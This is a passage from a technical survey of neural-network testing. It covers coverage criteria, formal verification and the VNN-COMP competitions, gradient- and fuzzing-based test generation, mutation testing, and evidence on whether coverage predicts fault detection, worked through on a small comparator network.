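Xie and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons matter in five image classifiers. With the settings they chose, the paths contained between 13% and 41% of the neurons in an average layer. Setting these neurons to zero changed 95.8% to 100% of the answers, which is unsurprising because removing the strongest evidence for an answer should change it. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed at most 2.1% of the answers in four of the networks and 12.5% in the fifth, which is better evidence that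 the selected neurons matter.

Clustering also seems to find real differences within a class. In the digit network, the average overlap between paths was 0.63 within a class and 0.39 between classes. After clustering, it was 0.71 within a cluster and 0.38 between clusters of the same class, so the paths for two ways of writing a 4 could overlap as little as those for a 4 and a 7. Clustering made no difference in the network trained on ImageNet photographs.

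To test sensitivity to errors, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with misclassified or adversarial ones. Both versions of the measure tended to rise more steadily than earlier criteria as the number of errors grew. However, the researchers rescaled each criterion's results to its own range, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but little about its size.

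They also measured output impartiality, which is high when a suite's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. For suites of 500 inputs, its average correlation with structure-based coverage was 0.87. Some correlation is expected because the buckets are divided by predicted class. With ten classes, a suite whose predictions all fall in the same class cannot exceed 10% coverage. Counting the predicted classes would reveal the same imbalance without access to neurons.

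### Causality-aware coverage

Two neurons can rise and fall together without one affecting the other, because both follow a third. ZhenlanJi, in *DL_CC*, the code repository for causality-aware coverage, argues that earlier criteria fail to represent how one neuron influences later ones. The new criterion measures how many of the network's causal connections a test suite can reveal. Ren and colleagues describe the procedure for a connection from x to y:

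1. List the other neurons v1, v2 and so on that feed y.
2. Over the whole test suite, calculate how strongly each of them varies with x. Its share is ri = |cov(vi, x)| / (sum of |cov(vj, x)| over all the listed neurons), where cov is the covariance.
3. Multiply each vi by 1 - ri, which shrinks the neurons that vary most closely with x.
4. Recalculate y with the shrunken values and the original x.
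5. Test statistically whether the new y is independent of x. If it is not, the suite has recovered the connection.

Coverage is the number of recovered connections divided by the number of connections in the network or in the layers selected.

The comparator is too small for this method. Only one other neuron feeds each b, so its share is 1 and step 3 removes it. For a1 → b2, this leaves ReLU(-a1), which is 0 for every input, so no test suite can recover that connection and coverage cannot exceed 75%. A more basic problem is that the method would miss the wrong bias. The bias changes how large a1 must be before b1 responds, but the method checks whether b1 depends on a1, which it does in both the faulty and correct networks.

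The repository reports that the criterion outperformed earlier ones on real test images, adversarial examples and inputs with hidden triggers, at moderate cost.

### What the criteria cost

Running the tests takes the same amount of computation for every criterion. The criteria differ in the records and calculations they require afterwards, which Ren and colleagues compare for most of these methods.

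| Criterion | What the tester records | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | One item per neuron | In proportion to tests × neurons |
| Combinations of t neurons in a layer | 2^t states for every group of t | Very fast as t rises |
| SS coverage | One item per connection | With the square of the number of tests, since it compares them in pairs |
| States of k-neuron paths | 2^k states per path | Multiplies with each layer added to the path |
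| Neuron Path Coverage | m buckets per layer of each abstract path | One relevance calculation for every training input and every test |
| Causality-aware coverage | A covariance matrix for each selected layer, and the connections | With the number of tests × the square of the layer width |

SS coverage needs about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tests, each involving every neuron, so Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments on language models. They also left out Neuron Path Coverage, because it needs a relevance method that is often impractical for testers and doesn't suit models that generate text. They kept causality-aware coverage but applied it to only three layers, which earlier work had found sufficient.

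Xie and colleagues timed several criteria on 1,000 tests. For VGG16, a large image classifier, neuron coverage took 30 seconds, k-multisection coverage took 146, and the two versions of Neuron Path Coverage took 120 and 203. These times exclude the preparatory run through the training data. A few minutes is acceptable at that scale, so whether Neuron Path Coverage is worth using depends much more on whether it helps to find faults than on its running time.

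### Formal verification

All the criteria so far judge a region of inputs by one or two tests from it, whereas formal verification considers every input in the region. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the tester writes the system as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

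For the comparator, the requirement is that y is above 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1 where x1 exceeds x2. The direct approach is to split the problem into activation patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs 0, so y becomes a simple linear formula:

- In pattern 1110, y = 2·x1 - 0.75. Inputs have this pattern only if x1 is above 0.375, so y is always positive. This case is proved.
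- In pattern 1111, y = 2·(x1 - x2) - 0.25. This is negative when the readings are close together, and (0.7, 0.6) is a counterexample.

With the bias of b1 corrected to 0, two cases prove the requirement for all inputs. When a2 is greater than a1, y = 2·a1. Otherwise, y = a1 + a2. In both cases, y is positive because a1 is positive whenever x1 exceeds x2.

No verifier could go through the patterns of a large network one by one, so verifiers also calculate bounds. Suppose x1 is anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and x2 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the faulty comparator:

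| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| a2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| b1 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| b2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| y | -0.25 | 1.35 |

The result is inconclusive because the bounds allow y to be negative. They are too loose because they combine the lowest b1 with the highest b2, although both depend on a2 and cannot take those values together. A better method carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. The table shows that all four neurons are active throughout the region, so y = 2·(x1 - x2) - 0.25, which is at least 0.15. This proves that the alarm sounds for every input in the region, without splitting the region.

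The bounds often leave some neurons undecided, so that each could be active or inactive somewhere in the region. The verifier then picks one, splits the problem into the two cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops any case it has proved and splits the others further. In the worst case, n undecided neurons still lead to 2^n cases, but one good bound can prove the property for millions of activation patterns at once. This method, called branch and bound, is the core of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN computes the bounds on GPUs and tightens them with gradient methods.

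Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams submitted tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, because a verifier that sometimes proves false statements is worse than having no verifier.

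These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

| Network | Size | Inputs the requirement covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five input numbers |
| Two vision transformers, for small photographs | 2 and 3 layers | Every colour value may change by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Three traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Every colour value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps |
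| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values may change |

The table lists the tasks the organisers set, so it may include networks about which no tool proved much. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel can change, most of VGG-16's neurons may have a fixed state, which leaves the verifier few neurons to split. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if the input region is wide.

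The vision transformers give a better idea of what verifiers can currently handle. The team behind α,β-CROWN had to simplify them to make verification feasible, using few layers and only three attention heads (the components that relate parts of the image to one another). These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The team then discarded the images for which an attack found an adversarial example or a basic verifier easily found a proof, and set a time limit of 100 seconds for each remaining image. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as even VGG-16, and their inputs are much harder to describe as ranges of numbers.

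For image classifiers, the usual requirement is that the answer stays the same under small changes to one photograph. A proof of this applies only to that photograph and slightly changed versions of it. It also doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake under every small change.

Requirements that come from knowledge of the task are more informative. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The company requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when certain inputs change, and to stay within a given range for given sensor readings. Nobody has to label individual examples to check these requirements.

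A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so rounding can determine whether a counterexample very close to the limit counts. To handle such cases, Ladner and colleagues now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If an output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not treat the result as refuting another tool's proof. An 8-bit version of a network can differ from the original by far more than 0.0001, so a tester should verify the version that will run.

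## Generating inputs that raise coverage

If no test has activated a neuron, a tester can search real data for an input that does, or use a program to construct one. Constructing one often takes less time and money, because real data must be collected and labelled. Guo and colleagues identify the assumption behind this work, that tests are more likely to reveal errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour.

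### Following the gradient

Training uses gradients to change the weights. A test generator can use them to change the input instead, with a step that raises a neuron's value:

new x = x + s · (gradient of the neuron's value at x)

This method is gradient ascent, and s controls the size of the step.

On its own, test T1 (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) activates every neuron in the comparator network except b2, so neuron coverage is 75%. While a1 and a2 are both active, the sum that b2 receives is (x1 + x2 - 0.5) - (x1 - x2) = 2·x2 - 0.5. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is (0, 2), so a gradient step changes only x2. With s = 0.15, one step raises x2 from 0 to 0.3 and the sum from -0.5 to 0.1, which activates b2 and brings coverage to 100%. The output is 1.15, so the alarm correctly sounds and the new test passes without finding the fault.

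Two more steps in the same direction would lead to (1, 0.6) and then (1, 0.9), where the output is -0.05 and the network misses the alarm. A program that stops at full coverage has no reason to take them. (The program also has to use the sum before the ReLU, because the gradient of an inactive neuron's activation value is zero and the search would never move.)

DeepXplore, the 2017 tool from Pei and colleagues, searches for coverage and errors at the same time. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that all of them put in the same class, c, picks one network at random and tries to increase:

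(the other networks' scores for c) - λ1 · (the chosen network's score for c) + λ2 · (the value of an inactive neuron)

The first two terms push the chosen network's prediction to change while the other networks' predictions stay the same, and the third raises coverage. The tester sets λ1 and λ2 to balance these goals. Once the networks' predictions differ, the program saves the input and moves on to the next starting input, called a seed.

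Suppose the second network is a comparator with the correct bias. At (1, 0.3) all neurons are active, so only the disagreement terms matter. With λ1 = 1 the search stalls, because the two outputs differ by 0.25 at every nearby input. With λ1 = 2 the gradient is (-2, 2), and a step of s = 0.15 leads to (0.7, 0.6), where only the correct network gives an alarm. A step of s = 0.2 would overshoot to (0.6, 0.7), where both networks correctly give no alarm.

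Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with 2,000 seeds for each of their 15 networks and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. Finding one took about a second on average on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left, but steered right into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. Reaching 100% neuron coverage took between 7 seconds and just over 3 minutes. The coverage figure excludes the fully connected layers because some of their neurons were very hard to activate.

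Including the coverage term made a modest difference. In three runs on handwritten digits, it raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point, reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth, and made the generated images differ from their seeds by 7% to 30% more. The last result shows only that the program changed each image more. Pei and colleagues call this greater diversity, but it doesn't show that the failures were more varied.

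DeepXplore picks its inactive neuron at random, and later tools use other fixed rules, such as choosing the neurons with the largest weights. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, found that no fixed rule was reliably the best, and that choosing from all neurons at random sometimes beat them. Their tool, Adapt, learns which neurons to choose as testing goes on:

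1. Describe each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in the last quarter of the layers and whether any test has activated it.
2. Create 100 random strategies. A strategy is a list of 29 numbers, one per feature, and a neuron's score is the total for the features it has.
3. For each strategy, use gradient ascent to raise the combined value of the ten neurons with the highest scores. Keep any new input that adds coverage and is close enough to the original.
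4. Take the strategies that covered the most neurons, mix them in pairs, add small random changes, and repeat step 3 with the results.

Lee and colleagues gave each tool 10 minutes per image on two small digit-recognition networks and an hour per image on two large photo-classification networks. On VGG-19, Adapt reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the best of five other techniques. Across all the experiments, Adapt found 4.9 times as many adversarial examples as the other techniques did on average. The most effective neuron-selection strategies usually favoured neurons in the last quarter of the layers, except on VGG-19, where those layers are fully connected.

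### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, which has found many serious bugs in ordinary software, coverage determines which of these inputs to alter further. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, applied it to neural networks:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, which at first contains only the seeds.
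2. Alter it slightly, for example by adding random noise to an image or replacing a character in a text.
3. Run the network and record the activations and the output.
4. If the output is wrong in the way the tester is looking for, save the input as a failure.
5. If the activations are new, add the input to the corpus. Go back to step 1.

TensorFuzz treats an input's activations as new if they are more than a distance L from those of every input in the corpus. Suppose the comparator's corpus contains T1 to T4 and L is 0.5. The activations for (0.8, 0.5) are 0.73 from the nearest earlier ones, so this input joins the corpus. The activations for the failing input (0.7, 0.6) are then 0.35 from those for (0.8, 0.5), so it doesn't join. The fuzzer would still report the failure if it tried this input, because step 4 checks every altered input, whether or not it adds coverage.

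Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier containing a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number". None of the images in the dataset triggered the error. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten of its runs, each with 100,000 samples. Gradient ascent would be hard to use here because no gradient measures how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

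They also compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a 16-bit copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. When the fuzzer could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, it found changed versions of 70% of the images it tried on which the two disagreed. Random search found none. In a third experiment, they looked for inputs that made a small language model produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, the fuzzer found inputs for six of the words and random search for one.

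Random noise is much less effective when changes have to be tiny. When Lee and colleagues kept altered images very close to the originals, TensorFuzz found no adversarial examples on any of their four networks, although it tried more inputs than Adapt.

*DeepHunter* (2018) describes a similar fuzzer that processes images in batches, alters them in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and filters out meaningless results. The more times it has altered an image, the less often it chooses that image. TensorFuzz instead favours images recently added to the corpus.

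The rule for choosing seeds has a large effect on how many of them lead to a failure. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared 84 set-ups, covering every combination of seven coverage criteria, three ways of choosing seeds and four image datasets. Each run had 15,000 iterations and started with every test image the network classified correctly. Only 7% of the seeds led to a failure with TensorFuzz's rule, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's rule and 78% with a new rule that limits the number of changes per original image to about 100.

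The seven criteria gave broadly similar coverage and similar results after retraining, but their running times differed hugely. On a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, fuzzing took six and a half days when guided by k-multisection coverage and 40 hours when guided by neuron coverage. The fastest criterion, which measures how far the network's final-layer values are from the average for the image's class, took about two hours. Its tests also reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, compared with 75.8% for the tests from the run guided by k-multisection coverage itself.

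Much of the remaining waste comes from processing one input at a time, since graphics chips can handle many at once. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, run the whole loop on batches. Each item in a batch has its own permitted range for every input number, and the size of a change depends on the width of that range. If x1 may vary from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6, a change of 10% of the width is 0.02 for x1 and 0.06 for x2. On six image classifiers, the batch fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a one-at-a-time fuzzer and found up to four times as many violations in the same time.

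### Solving for the input

Concolic testing alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and treating its inputs as unknowns in a set of equations. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method for neural networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. To activate a neuron, it works as follows:

1. Run the existing tests and choose the one that comes closest to activating the neuron.
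2. Fix the state of every neuron in the earlier layers as it was in that test. The network up to the target neuron is now a set of linear formulas.
3. Require the target neuron to be active, and have a linear programming solver find the input that meets all these conditions with the smallest change.
4. Add the new input to the suite if it is close enough to an input with a known label. Otherwise, try again until the time runs out.

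Starting from T1, the solver would activate b2 by raising x2 to just over 0.25. The resulting test would also pass, and it would be further from the fault than (1, 0.3) because the solver makes the smallest change it can.

If the suite contained both T1 and T4, the tool would fail at first. It would start from T4, because the sum for b2 is closer to zero there (-0.45) than in T1 (-0.5). But a2 is inactive in T4, which rules out an active b2, so the solver would find no solution. A failed attempt therefore does not prove that the neuron cannot be activated.

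DeepConcolic reached 85% to 99% neuron coverage on networks for digits and small photographs, starting from one image. DeepXplore, also starting from one image, reached 78% to 83% on the same networks. It finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. DeepXplore normally starts from more than one image, so the comparison probably understates the coverage it can reach.

High coverage did not guarantee many failures. On the digit network, 13.93% of the tests for neuron coverage were adversarial examples when the researchers limited the largest change to any pixel, and 0.53% were when they limited the number of changed pixels. The method also takes a lot of computation as networks grow. Lee and colleagues consider it effective for small networks but unproven on those of realistic size. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), the tool accepts feed-forward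 networks with fully connected or convolutional layers.

### Finding the right answers without labels

A generated input comes without a label, and paying people to label thousands of them would cancel out much of the saving. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. If three networks classify an image as a car and one classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong, and DeepXplore treats the majority's answer as correct.

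Differential testing of this kind finds nothing when all the networks make the same mistake. It also works poorly when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared a digit-recognition network with copies trained on slightly different data. DeepXplore needed an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement when 10,000 of the 60,000 training images differed, and found none in 1,000 steps when one image differed. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) argues that the need for several networks prevents the method from scaling to state-of-the-art ones.

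Metamorphic testing needs only one network and a known relation between inputs and outputs. For image classifiers, the usual relation is that a little fog or blur should not change the answer. The comparator's relation is stronger, because the alarm should sound for exactly one of the two orders when two different readings swap places. The network gives no alarm at (0.7, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.7), so the tester can tell that one of these answers is wrong without knowing which.

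A weaker relation can fail to reveal the fault. For example, adding the same amount to both readings should leave the network's answer unchanged. Changing (0.7, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.7) satisfies this relation because the network fails to raise the alarm in both cases.

### Unrealistic, mislabelled and duplicate tests

A search guided only by activations can easily produce inputs that the network would never receive in use. Some are easy to detect, such as an image with a pixel value above the maximum or a reading of 1.2 for the comparator. Programs can keep every number within its permitted range, as Zhang and Sui do, but this doesn't rule out an image of random noise, because its pixel values are also valid.

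Pei and colleagues restrict how DeepXplore can change an input. For images, it can make every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, cover part of the picture with a rectangle, or add small black spots like dirt on a lens. For Android malware, it can only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app keeps working. Someone who knows the task has to write these rules for each type of input.

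A realistic input can still have the wrong label. Suppose a tester assumes that changing x1 by up to 0.2 never changes the comparator's correct output. The alarm correctly sounds at (0.8, 0.65) and correctly stays silent at (0.6, 0.65), but the oracle would report the silence as a failure. With images, people find this problem when they look at the reported failures and agree with the network.

Testers usually limit how much an input can change so that its label stays correct, but no single limit works for every kind of change. Light fog changes nearly every pixel without hiding a traffic sign, while changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another. Vekariya and colleagues dropped the usual distance limits to test fog, rain and blur, which makes it more important to check the images by eye. A tester can label a random sample of the failures by hand to estimate how many of the rest are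 genuine.

Near-duplicates are harder to notice because they make the results look impressive. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a tool called DLFuzz was given 20 images of digits and produced about 21,600 adversarial examples, but they all came from one image and the network gave them all the same wrong label. Adapt produced about 19,100, which came from 16 of the images and included 48 different combinations of original image and wrong label. DLFuzz had kept choosing the most active neurons, and these hardly changed during the search.

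Counting these combinations, along with the seeds that led to at least one failure, is therefore more informative than counting failures, although several combinations may still have the same underlying cause.

### Retraining on generated tests

Developers can add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images, labelled by majority vote, to the 60,000 used to train three digit readers. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with 100 random or adversarial images. The digit readers in their main experiments were already more than 98% accurate, so the networks with the larger gains presumably started with lower accuracy.

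DeepXplore can also help find bad training data. In one experiment, 30% of the 9s in a training set were deliberately mislabelled as 1s. DeepXplore then generated images that a network trained on this data classified as 1 and a network trained on the correct labels classified as 9. A search for the training images most similar to these identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones.

Vekariya and colleagues retrained on a much larger scale. They trained on failures found with one coverage criterion and tested on failures found with others:

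| Images | Failures generated | Accuracy on failures before retraining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 163,327 | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers | 261,509 | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 190,984 | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 923,289 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

Accuracy before retraining is low because the fuzzer saved only images that the network got wrong. The two sets of failures came from the same pool of seeds and the same kinds of change, so the gains show that retraining improved accuracy on these changes, but not necessarily on others. Every set-up used a coverage criterion, so the experiment can't show whether randomly altered images would have worked as well.

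Accuracy on the original test images fell by 2 to 3 points for traffic signs and rose by more than 3 for the 100-class photographs. But the seeds were test images, so the networks had trained on altered copies of many of the images used to check them. Even with this advantage, retraining on the failures found with TensorFuzz's seed rule lowered accuracy on the original images by 21 points on average, and by 43 points for the 100-class photographs. Those failures came from a small share of the seeds, and Vekariya and colleagues suggest the networks overfitted to them. A fairer check of a retrained network would use new images, altered in ways the retraining data did not include.

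## Checking whether a high-coverage suite finds faults

In mutation testing, a tester plants faults in a network to find out whether a suite can detect them. The tester makes copies of the network, called mutants, each with one deliberate change, and runs the suite on all of them. The suite kills a mutant if the results differ from those of the original network; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the suite kills.

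Mutation testing comes from testing ordinary software, where a mutant might have "or" instead of "and" in one line. It assumes, as *DeepMetis* (2021) states, that a suite that exposes artificial faults will also expose real ones.

### Mutants of the comparator network

Here are eight mutants of the comparator network. A test kills a mutant if the mutant and the original make different decisions about the alarm.

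| Change | Do T1 to T4 kill it? | An input that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a1 | Yes | T1 |
| Remove b2 | Yes | T2 |
| Add x2 in a1 instead of subtracting it | Yes | T2 |
| Add a1 in b2 instead of subtracting it | Yes | T1 |
| Change the bias of b1 from -0.25 to 0 | No | (0.7, 0.6) |
| Change the bias of a2 from -0.5 to 0 | No | (0.2, 0) |
| Remove the ReLU from b2 | No | (0.2, 0) |
| Remove a2 | No | (0.75, 0.55) |

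The suite has 100% neuron coverage and 100% SS coverage, but its mutation score is 4 out of 8, or 50%. It detects drastic changes, such as a reversed sign, but misses changes that only shift the point at which the alarm sounds. The network makes the same decisions on T1 to T4 for any bias of b1 from 0 down to just above -0.45, so these tests provide almost no evidence about whether -0.25 is right.

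The mutant with a bias of 0 is the correct network. Killing a mutant does not require an oracle, because mutation testing compares each mutant with the network under test, which may itself be wrong. The two networks give different outputs on (0.7, 0.6), but the tester needs an oracle to know that the mutant's output is correct.

The score also depends on what counts as killing a mutant. If any change in the output counted, T1 would kill this mutant, because y is 1.5 instead of 1.25. The score would then rise even though no test had revealed a wrong decision.

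Some mutants survive every possible test. Removing the ReLU from b1 makes y more negative for some inputs, but the alarm was already off for all of those inputs. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. Nobody can check every possible input to a large network, so a surviving mutant there may reveal a gap in the suite or be equivalent.

### Mutation operators and their cost

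A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants. Two teams proposed operators for neural networks in 2018, according to *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021). Shen and colleagues' MuNN changes a network that has already finished training, while DeepMutation can also change the training data or the program that builds the network. A later version, DeepMutation++, added operators for recurrent networks, which process sequences. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the operators in the two original sets:

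| What changes | Examples | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Duplicate or remove some examples, add noise, give some examples wrong labels | Yes |
| Training program | Add or remove a layer, remove an activation function | Yes |
| Trained network | Change weights or biases, delete neurons, swap activation functions, shuffle weights | No |

DeepCrime, a later tool, makes its changes before training and bases them on studies of mistakes developers make. Many of its operators have adjustable strength. For example, the tester chooses what percentage of training examples to mislabel. A suite that detects the change when 5% of the labels are wrong is more sensitive than one that detects it only at 50%.

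Such mutants are slow to produce because they have to be trained. If a network takes an hour to train and a tester wants 50 mutants with ten trained copies of each, training them takes 500 hours, plus ten hours for ten copies of the original. Changing a number in a stored network takes almost no time, so with 50 mutants of this kind, most of the time is spent running the suite 50 times.

Researchers disagree about whether mutants made by changing a trained network, which take less computation to make, are good enough. *MuFF* (2025) cites an experiment by DeepCrime's developers in which DeepMutation++ mutants were less sensitive than DeepCrime's to differences between suites. It then investigates why and uses the findings to design a better tool for changing trained networks. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) cites more favourable results,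 in which changes to trained networks were the more sensitive kind and correlated strongly with the ability to detect faults. Developers are far more likely to mislabel data than to enter a single weight incorrectly, however, and the paper acknowledges that changes to trained networks may not resemble real faults.

Researchers also disagree about whether changing the training data counts as mutation testing. One view is that training resembles writing a program until it passes a set of tests, so the training data is the test suite and changing it does not put a fault in the product. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) disagrees, because the data determines what the network learns, whereas a test only checks what it has learned. The paper's view seems better for a tester, since bad data is a common cause of network failures.

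### Allowing for randomness in training

In ordinary mutation testing, one different result is enough to kill a mutant. This rule fails for mutants that need new training. *D-Score* (2023) notes that training a network twice on the same data, with nothing changed, often produces two networks that disagree on some inputs. Almost any suite would therefore "kill" a retrained copy with no mutation.

DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant several times each and compares their accuracies statistically. Suppose five copies of the original score 98.0%, 98.3%, 97.9%, 98.2% and 98.1% on the suite. A mutant whose copies score 97.8%, 98.2%, 97.9%, 98.1% and 98.0% survives, because the difference is well within the normal variation. The suite kills a mutant whose copies all score between 96.9% and 97.3%.

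Retraining can still change the verdict on a borderline mutant. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* calls the usual test flaky for this reason, and treats killing a mutant as a probability instead of a yes or no.

Comparing average accuracy also means that adding tests can stop a suite from killing a mutant, a problem that *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* aims to fix. Suppose a suite has ten tests, and a mutant fails three that the original passes. The gap in accuracy is 30 percentage points. Now add 990 tests on which the two agree. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points, which in the example above is no more than the variation between copies of the original. The larger suite no longer kills the mutant, although it still contains the three tests that exposed it. A tester can avoid this by checking whether the mutant's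 copies fail any individual test consistently more often than the original's copies do.

Mutation scores seem to respond to errors better than coverage does. Jahangirova and colleagues compared the two in 2020 on suites with different error rates, and Guo and colleagues report that mutation operators were more sensitive than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. One weakness Guo and colleagues mention is that existing operators often ignore how varied the input features are.

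### Suite size and coverage

Measuring coverage takes much less computation than training hundreds of mutants, but it is a useful substitute only if suites with higher coverage find more faults. Comparing many suites to check this can mislead when they differ in size, because a larger suite usually covers more items and also has more chances to hit a failure. Coverage and the number of faults found would then rise together even if they were otherwise unrelated.

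Researchers found this problem in ordinary software first. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) summarise the main studies in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. Namin and Andrews found that in C and C++ programs, coverage was only sometimes correlated with effectiveness among suites of the same size. Inozemtseva and Holmes found a low to moderate correlation in Java programs. Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between effectiveness and the number of assertions, the lines in a test that check a result.

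Early experiments on networks, including those in *DeepGauge*, added adversarial examples to a suite without controlling for its size. Yan and colleagues show that this can be misleading. Their initial 5,000 images of digits gave 61.53% k-multisection coverage on LeNet-5. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for faults

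In the same experiments, adversarial examples stood in for faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that this makes high coverage appear linked to finding faults. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activity into many small regions. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere among these regions, while the natural inputs a tester can collect are very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere. Li and colleagues think this search, rather than high coverage, probably explains the faults that earlier researchers reported.

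*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* reports that Li and colleagues also argue that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural mistakes. The criteria are also too coarse for the comparator network, where (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.5) add the same k-multisection coverage to T1 to T4 but only (0.7, 0.6) fails. In experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a suite's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it. Their study was preliminary and used only two datasets.

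In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a target for generating inputs. They used four networks for digits, two for small photographs and two for steering a car. They altered the images with two standard attacks, CW and PGD, to cause mistakes. To each attack they added a term that rewards a more even spread of activation within a layer, which usually raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, so suite size could not explain the results.

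They measured the share of images that fooled the network, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For each property, they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage across networks, attacks and other settings, including four activation thresholds:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
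|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations between coverage and success at fooling the network came from one digit classifier with ten hidden layers, under the CW attack. A similar classifier with five layers had weak negative correlations at the same two thresholds, so a tester could hardly predict from one network how coverage would relate to attack success on another.

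The experiment is better evidence against maximising neuron coverage than against measuring it. The attack and the coverage term compete, so too strong a coverage term is bound to make the attack less successful. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded with the coverage term switched off, 53% with its weight set to 1, and 35% with its weight set to 100,000. A suite of naturally varied images might behave differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

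### Suites of equal size

Yan and colleagues make the most careful case that coverage has some use. They compared eight measures on ten combinations of network and dataset, including speech and text as well as images. For each combination and type of attack, they built 500 suites of 800 inputs, and the share of inputs that caused errors ranged from 0 to 70% across suites. Every suite for a classifier included all the classes.

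They used Spearman correlation to compare the ranking of the suites by coverage with their ranking by number of errors. It is 1 if the rankings match, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They then ran two more experiments. One kept the share of errors at 50% and varied the number of classes in the suite. The other varied the share of errors again, but took all the inputs from a tenth of the classes.

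These are the results for ResNet-20, which sorts photographs into ten classes, with adversarial examples from the CW attack:

| Measure | Correlation with errors, all classes | Correlation with number of classes | Correlation with errors, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | -0.03 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| k-multisection coverage | -0.75 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
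| Boundary coverage | -0.04 | -0.90 | -0.19 |
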